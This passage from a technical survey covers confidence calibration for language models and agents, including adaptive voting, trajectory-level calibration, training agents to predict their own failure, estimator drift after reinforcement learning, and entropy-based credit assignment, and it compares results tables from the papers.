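and stops when P reaches a threshold. P can be read as the probability that the leading answer would keep its lead over the runner-up if sampling continued. When every sample gives the same answer, P equals 1 − 0.5^(c₁ + 1). With a threshold of 0.95, CAS stops after four samples if each has a confidence of 0.9, and after twelve if each has a confidence of 0.3. Adaptive-Consistency, an earlier method that uses the same formula but counts every sample as 1, would stop after four in both cases.

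Yang, Yuan and colleagues ran all three voting methods on the C3RL-trained Qwen model. They adjusted the thresholds so that CAS and Adaptive-Consistency matched the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples. The table shows the average number of samples per question:

| Questions | Majority vote | Adaptive-Consistency | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 64 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Other text questions | 64 | 12.9 | 5.2 |
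| Questions with images | 64 | 15.2 | 7.1 |

The advertised saving of "up to 12.33 times" is relative to a fixed vote on other text questions. Most of the reduction in samples comes from stopping when the answers agree, which doesn't require stated confidence. Adding confidence saved a further 20% of samples in the training domain and more than half elsewhere. With the untrained model, CAS had little advantage over Adaptive-Consistency, so the calibration training mattered.

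The extra samples also went to questions where they helped. In tests by Yang, Yuan and colleagues on text questions outside the training domain, going up to 64 samples raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.5% on questions that CAS had not settled within four samples, but changed it by less than 0.2 points on the rest.

CAS has little advantage over Adaptive-Consistency when the limit is below eight samples. A developer would also need labeled questions to choose the threshold, since the reported savings depend on matching a known accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes methods that instead adjust computation within a single answer. For code, UnCert-CoT measures uncertainty at points such as the start of a new line and reasons step by step only where uncertainty is high. MUR tracks uncertainty throughout a solution and gives more computation to uncertain steps. Zhang and colleagues say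 this cuts computation by more than half while improving accuracy.

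## Confidence over long answers and long tasks

A short answer has one natural place for a confidence estimate, directly after it. A long solution or a task with many actions has many such places, and the estimates can refer to different events. LoVeC, for instance, rates single sentences. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a blue cotton shirt for under $30 in an online shop, and the agent starts by typing a search query. Three probabilities are easy to confuse:

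- *Step confidence* is the probability that one step is right, for example that the query is a sensible one.
- *Answer confidence* is the probability that a finished result is right, for example that the shirt the agent bought meets the request.
- *Task confidence* is the probability that the agent will succeed from here, given what has happened so far and how it tends to act.

The query may be perfect while the task is hopeless because the shop has no such shirt.

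If a task has twenty steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, and a single error makes the whole task fail, the chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. An agent that states 98% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated about the steps, but a user who takes that number as its confidence in the whole task will overestimate the chance of success by about 31 percentage points.

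The multiplication depends on both assumptions. If all the errors fell in the same 2% of tasks, the agent would complete 98% of them. If the agent noticed and undid nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.2% of steps would leave an uncorrected mistake, and the agent would complete a twenty-step task 96% of the time. A developer therefore can't calculate task confidence from step confidence without knowing how errors cluster and how many the agent repairs. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, adds that many tasks allow several routes to the goal, so it may not be clear whether a single step was right.

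### RLCM and confidence during reasoning

Reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM) trains a model whose confidence can be read partway through a solution. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, proceed as follows:

1. They cut each solution at several preset lengths.
2. At each cut, they make the model stop reasoning and answer several times. The share of right answers is Y.
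3. A probe, here a small two-layer network, reads the model's activations at the cut and predicts Y. Its prediction is C.
4. The model earns +1 or −1 for its final answer, plus λ times a margin: the average C at cuts where Y is at least one half, minus the average C at the other cuts.

Suppose the shares at four cuts are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the probe predicts 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The margin is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40, which adds 0.04 to the reward at λ = 0.1.

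C estimates the chance of a right answer if the model stopped now. C is lower than task confidence when more reasoning would help. A solution that would fail 90% of the time if cut off early may still reach the right answer if the model continues.

The margin is largest when C is 1 at every cut on one side and 0 at every cut on the other, even if Y is only 0.55, so it is not a proper scoring rule. Calibration comes from the probe's cross-entropy training, which doesn't alter the model. The margin instead changes the model's reasoning by favoring solutions in which the probe separates promising stretches from unpromising ones. IPoET uses its estimator in much the same way. The margin also depends on the level of confidence, although Wang, Zuo and colleagues describe it as relative. If every cut falls on the promising side, the other side's missing average counts as 0, and the model gets more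 reward for higher confidence.

The training used maths problems and started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The maths columns show averages over five test sets. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Method | Source of confidence | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | LiveCodeBench ECE | GPQA ECE |
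|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Probe | 54.3% | 0.101 | 0.182 | 0.263 |
| GRPO | Probe | 62.1% | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.054 |
| RLCR | Stated | 61.0% | 0.189 | 0.218 | 0.517 |
| RLCM | Probe | 61.8% | 0.091 | 0.051 | 0.044 |

The fairest comparison for RLCM is with GRPO, because both methods use a probe. RLCM lowered ECE on maths by 0.039 and accuracy by 0.3 points. The gap between RLCM and RLCR is larger, but it reflects both the different reward and the use of a probe instead of a stated number. On MATH-500, RLCR was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.065 against 0.133, because RLCM's probe was underconfident on these easier problems.

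An ablation kept the probe and changed only the reward. Averaged over three hard maths sets, ECE was 0.247 with a Brier penalty on the final confidence, 0.112 with a Brier penalty at the intermediate cuts and 0.084 with RLCM's margin. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring confidence during the reasoning, and a smaller part came from using a margin.

With a budget of 8,000 tokens per solution, weighting votes by confidence also raised the RLCM model's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%, and the GRPO model's from 71.9% to 72.3%.

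### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

An agent's *trajectory* is the sequence of its thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt at a task. A mistake early in the trajectory can spoil everything after it, even when the agent is fully confident in its last step. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) therefore estimates confidence from the token probabilities of all the steps. The method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), does not change the agent.

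HTC reduces each trajectory to 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it fluctuates within a step. A third set covers the first and last steps, where a bad start or an unsettled ending may show. The rest describe the trajectory's shape, such as the number of steps and their length. A logistic formula turns the 48 numbers x into a confidence:

C = σ(w · x + b)

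HTC learns the weights w and the constant b from trajectories labeled as successes or failures. One of its two versions, HTC-Reduced, penalizes nonzero weights so that only the most useful features remain. A small formula suits the problem because each labeled trajectory requires a complete run of the agent. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 trajectories, HTC had a lower average error than five larger or more flexible predictors, and its results varied much less between runs.

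Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very difficult expert questions.

| Source of confidence | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.66, 0.121 | 0.59, 0.454 | 0.61, 0.656 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.70, 0.101 | 0.61, 0.424 | 0.60, 0.686 |
| Same, rescaled | 0.70, 0.071 | 0.61, 0.139 | 0.63, 0.436 |
| HTC-Reduced | 0.75, 0.068 | 0.71, 0.102 | 0.64, 0.031 |

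On GPQA, HTC both ranked answers better and gave more accurate probabilities. Its most striking result was on HLE, where ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but its ranking of answers improved only slightly, with AUROC rising from 0.61 to 0.64. HTC's Brier score on HLE was 0.090, which is what a constant forecast of 10% would score if the agent solved 10% of the questions. HTC probably learned mostly that the agent usually fails on HLE, since the constant b lets the formula lower every confidence at once.

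Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the outcomes to produce the labels, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases checked. Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained a general version of HTC on several datasets, and it had the lowest ECE of the methods they tried on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. In these tests HTC rated completed trajectories, so its output was answer confidence and came too late to stop a failing attempt.

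### Agentic Uncertainty Quantification

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (AUQ; Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence during the attempt and needs no training. It prompts an agent to state its confidence and a reason for any doubt at every step. Both stay in the agent's memory and are available when it chooses the next action. When confidence falls below a threshold, typically set at 0.8 or higher, the agent reconsiders its action in three parallel samples, each prompted with the reason for doubt, and takes the action with the highest total confidence. If that total is still too low, the agent reloads its full history and tries again.

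To compare stated confidence with the outcome of a task, one number has to represent the whole trajectory. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues use the last confidence, the lowest or the average. The table adds the product for comparison:

| Rule | Four steps at 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 | Twenty steps at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.67 |

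Using the last step's confidence for the whole task leaves out any doubtful step in the middle, and averaging over all steps reduces that step's effect. Using the lowest confidence is too pessimistic if the agent later fixed the problem. When an agent states 0.98 at every step, all three rules give a twenty-step task the same confidence as a one-step task. They account for the risk that accumulates over a task only to the extent that the agent's stated confidences already do.

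The tests used two simulated environments. ALFWorld describes household tasks in text, such as heating an object and putting it away, and WebShop is a mock online store. ReAct, the baseline, is an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. These are the ECE values:

| Method | ALFWorld: last | Lowest | Average | WebShop: last | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.306 | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.342 |
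| Memory of doubts only | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.221 |
| Reconsidering only | 0.205 | 0.131 | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.262 | 0.242 |
| Both | 0.174 | 0.093 | 0.162 | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.215 |

On ALFWorld, the lowest confidence was the best summary for every agent. On WebShop, the lowest confidence was a worse summary than the last confidence for both agents that reconsidered doubtful actions. This would make sense if those agents often repaired a weak step, because a repair doesn't raise the lowest confidence.

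Keeping a record of doubts lowered ECE in every column, and adding reconsideration usually raised it again. But AUQ also changes what the agent does, and an overconfident agent's ECE falls when it completes more tasks, even if its confidence stays the same. These figures therefore don't measure the quality of the confidence alone.

### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara trains the agent itself to state task confidence. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B writes an action and a number c for its chance of eventually completing the task. If the attempt succeeds, the outcome Y is 1 for every step in it, and otherwise it is 0 for every step. The calibration reward is

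r = 1 − (c − Y)²

which is a Brier score and therefore proper. GRPO already makes several attempts at each task, so the outcomes cost nothing extra. In live training, the advantage of a step is

A = (Y − group mean of Y) + (r − group mean of r)

The formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the bias toward extreme forecasts that Bereket and Leskovec found. The sum Y + r is RLCR's reward plus 1, so a model gains nothing by failing on purpose and reporting 0% confidence.

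Hathidara first trained on recorded attempts in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. All three are simulations. The AUROC values compare every step of successful attempts with every step of failed ones:

| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and text length alone | Trained, with these two factored out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
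| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The fourth column shows why a high AUROC over all steps can mislead. When failed attempts run longer than successful ones, late steps mostly belong to failures, so a rule that lowers confidence with every step can get a high AUROC without using any information about the task. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula based on step number and text length outperformed the trained confidence. The last column shows that the model still learned something beyond position from training.

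Hathidara then trained the agent live in ALFWorld with four versions of the calibration reward, and tested the first three steps separately because step number alone predicts success no better than chance there. AUROC on these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 with the calibration rewards. A control run that rewarded only task success and correct output format reached 0.71. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training. The agent still completed only about one task in five.

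Expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this came from the agent becoming less confident overall. Its mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

One version added a small bonus, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. With the bonus, the best number to state for a true chance p is no longer p but

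c = (2p + 0.4)/2.8

which is 18% when p is 5.7%. That version ended with an ECE of 0.115. A version that rewarded confidences for differing from the group's average instead ended at 0.054.

The trained agent predicts some failures when it takes its first action, before it has received any feedback. AUROC at that step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks.

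The agent learned which tasks it tends to fail, but not when an attempt at a feasible task was going wrong. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task, the agent's first confidence distinguished them no better than chance, and training brought no clear improvement in the first three steps. A system can use such a signal to decide at the outset whether to hand a task to a person, but the signal is much less useful for deciding when to abandon an attempt and start again.

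Live training was more promising in TextWorld, where AUROC for comparing attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but showed no gain over the full attempt. In WebShop, live training was inconclusive because the agent succeeded at too few test tasks.

### Estimators that fail after further training

HTC and similar estimators learn from the trajectories of one particular model. If the developer later trains that model with reinforcement learning, its trajectories change. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, trained six estimators on Qwen2.5-3B and applied them to a version that Search-R1, a reinforcement learning method, had taught to use a search engine. These are the AUROC values on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

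| Estimator | What it uses | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE, logistic regression | Intermediate and final predictions inside the network | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| MICE, random forest | Same | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| CCPS | Response of the activations to small disturbances | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| HTC | Trajectory features | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with the model before its post-training | 0.659 | 0.656 |
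| P(Sufficient) | Whether the collected information suffices for an answer | 0.627 | 0.689 |

The three estimators that use the network's internals, CCPS and the two versions of MICE, lost the most and ended up below all the others. HTC lost less but still fell below P(Sufficient).

To find the cause, Ren and colleagues restricted the test to questions where both models had the same search results and the same final answer. The loss shrank but persisted. They then replaced the trained model's reasoning with the original model's, keeping the search results and answer the same. This recovered 45% and 52% of the remaining loss for the two MICE estimators, but only 11% for CCPS. Changed reasoning is therefore one cause among several. They didn't run this control on HTC, so the reason for its decline is less certain.

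Hathidara observed a similar reversal with token entropy. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did. Offline training cut the average entropy to about a sixth of its earlier value. Afterwards, entropy tended to be lower on the steps that led to failure, and low entropy predicted success worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop.

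Retraining an estimator requires new labels. Ren and colleagues found a signal that remains useful after reinforcement learning without them: the stability of the answer. To measure it, they keep the trajectory up to the final answer, sample five short answers from that point, and check how well these agree. Stability had an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on four question sets, both before and after reinforcement learning. Their method, StaR-TTA, learns on the original model how stability and other features relate to correctness, then adjusts its ranking of the new model's trajectories so that stable ones tend to score higher.

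Averaged over four question sets, StaR-TTA had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with about 0.65 for the best older estimators. The estimator reached 0.704 without the adjustment, so most of this lead came from including stability among the features. Like every agreement signal, stability can be high when the answers are wrong, since all five may repeat an error from a false page that a search returned.

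### Search tools and code tools

The kind of tool an agent uses may also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured the average confidence of Qwen2.5-3B in its wrong answers, using only questions that it got wrong in all three settings:

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
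| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its mistakes, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and the model treats the presence of results as support for its answer.

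The experiment fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about maths, where the model was far more confident to begin with. Even with code, its average confidence in wrong answers was at least 87%, so a code tool doesn't replace calibration training.

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents to state their confidence. They worried that RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same reward, 0, when the stated confidence is zero. For a stated confidence q, their margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR) gives 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, this is β times RLCR's reward, plus 1 for a right answer, and stating the true chance of being right is still optimal. If they differ, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule.

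| Model | Reward | Natural Questions accuracy | ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness and format | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| | RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| | MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness and format | 61.1% | 0.363 | 40.7% | 0.441 |
| | RLCR | 65.2% | 0.221 | 24.4% | 0.050 |
| | MSCR | 69.3% | 0.238 | 40.9% | 0.150 |

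RLCR produced the lowest ECE in every column, but in three of the four cases it either lost a lot of accuracy or had none of MSCR's accuracy gain. With RLCR, the smaller model answered about half as many Natural Questions correctly as it did with the correctness reward. RLCR adds little reward for a correct answer given with low confidence, so a model that initially fails most questions may stop attempting to answer them.

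The scores support this reading. On both question sets, the smaller RLCR model's Brier score equals its ECE to three decimals. This happens when a model states only 0% or 100%, because squaring an error of 0 or 1 doesn't change it. The model seems to have sorted questions into those it would try to answer and those it wouldn't. The smaller MSCR model's two scores are also nearly equal, so it too probably used few intermediate values.

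During training, the agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Xuan and colleagues then connected them to a live web search service. They report that the MSCR agents were still better calibrated than agents trained without a calibration reward, at about the same accuracy. This is evidence that calibration can persist outside a simulated setting, at least for short factual questions. The ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop results include no such test. Those simulations return success or failure as soon as an attempt ends, which would not always happen in a real shop or household.

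### Entropy as a guide to credit

In a long task, the model has to learn dozens of steps from a single reward at the end. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive action. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Entropy-Modulated Policy Gradients (EMPG), which uses entropy to divide the credit among the steps.

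They start from a property of the update itself. When a model picks a token with probabilities π, the expected squared size of the gradient with respect to the network's raw scores for the tokens is

1 − Σ π(v)²

One minus the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.62 when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but only 0.04 when they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Confident choices therefore get small updates even when they are right, and uncertain ones get large, noisy updates.

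EMPG counteracts this. It averages the token entropy over each step, rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1 within the batch, and multiplies the attempt's advantage by

g = e^(−kH) / (average of e^(−kH) over the batch)

where H is the step's rescaled entropy and k sets the strength. Suppose a batch has just two steps, with H at 0.1 and 0.9, and k is 1. The factors are 1.38 and 0.62. If the attempt succeeded with an advantage of +1, the confident step gets +1.38 and the uncertain one +0.62. If it failed with an advantage of −1, they get −1.38 and −0.62, so a confident step in a failed attempt draws the heaviest penalty. A second term adds a bonus when the next step has low entropy.

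EMPG improved success rates in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate from 65.6% to 73.7% with GRPO, and from 80.8% to 88.1% with DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. With DAPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 90.0% to 91.6% in ALFWorld and from 79.6% to 82.7% in WebShop. On search tasks, EMPG raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.0 to 65.3.

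Wang, Liu and colleagues write that EMPG "re-calibrates" the learning signal, but they mean that it changes the size of updates. The agent states no confidence, and the method doesn't compare entropy with how often steps of that entropy are right. An agent could succeed more often after this training and still be just as sure when it fails. Only the outcome term depends on whether an attempt succeeds, and the formula adds the bonus for a predictable next step even in failed attempts, so it rewards certainty whether or not that certainty is justified.

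Entropy also shows only indirectly which steps mattered, because an agent can be certain of a trivial step and unsure of the decisive one. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for steps where the agent's choice could have decided whether the task succeeded, and trains only on those where the outcome confirms that the choice mattered.
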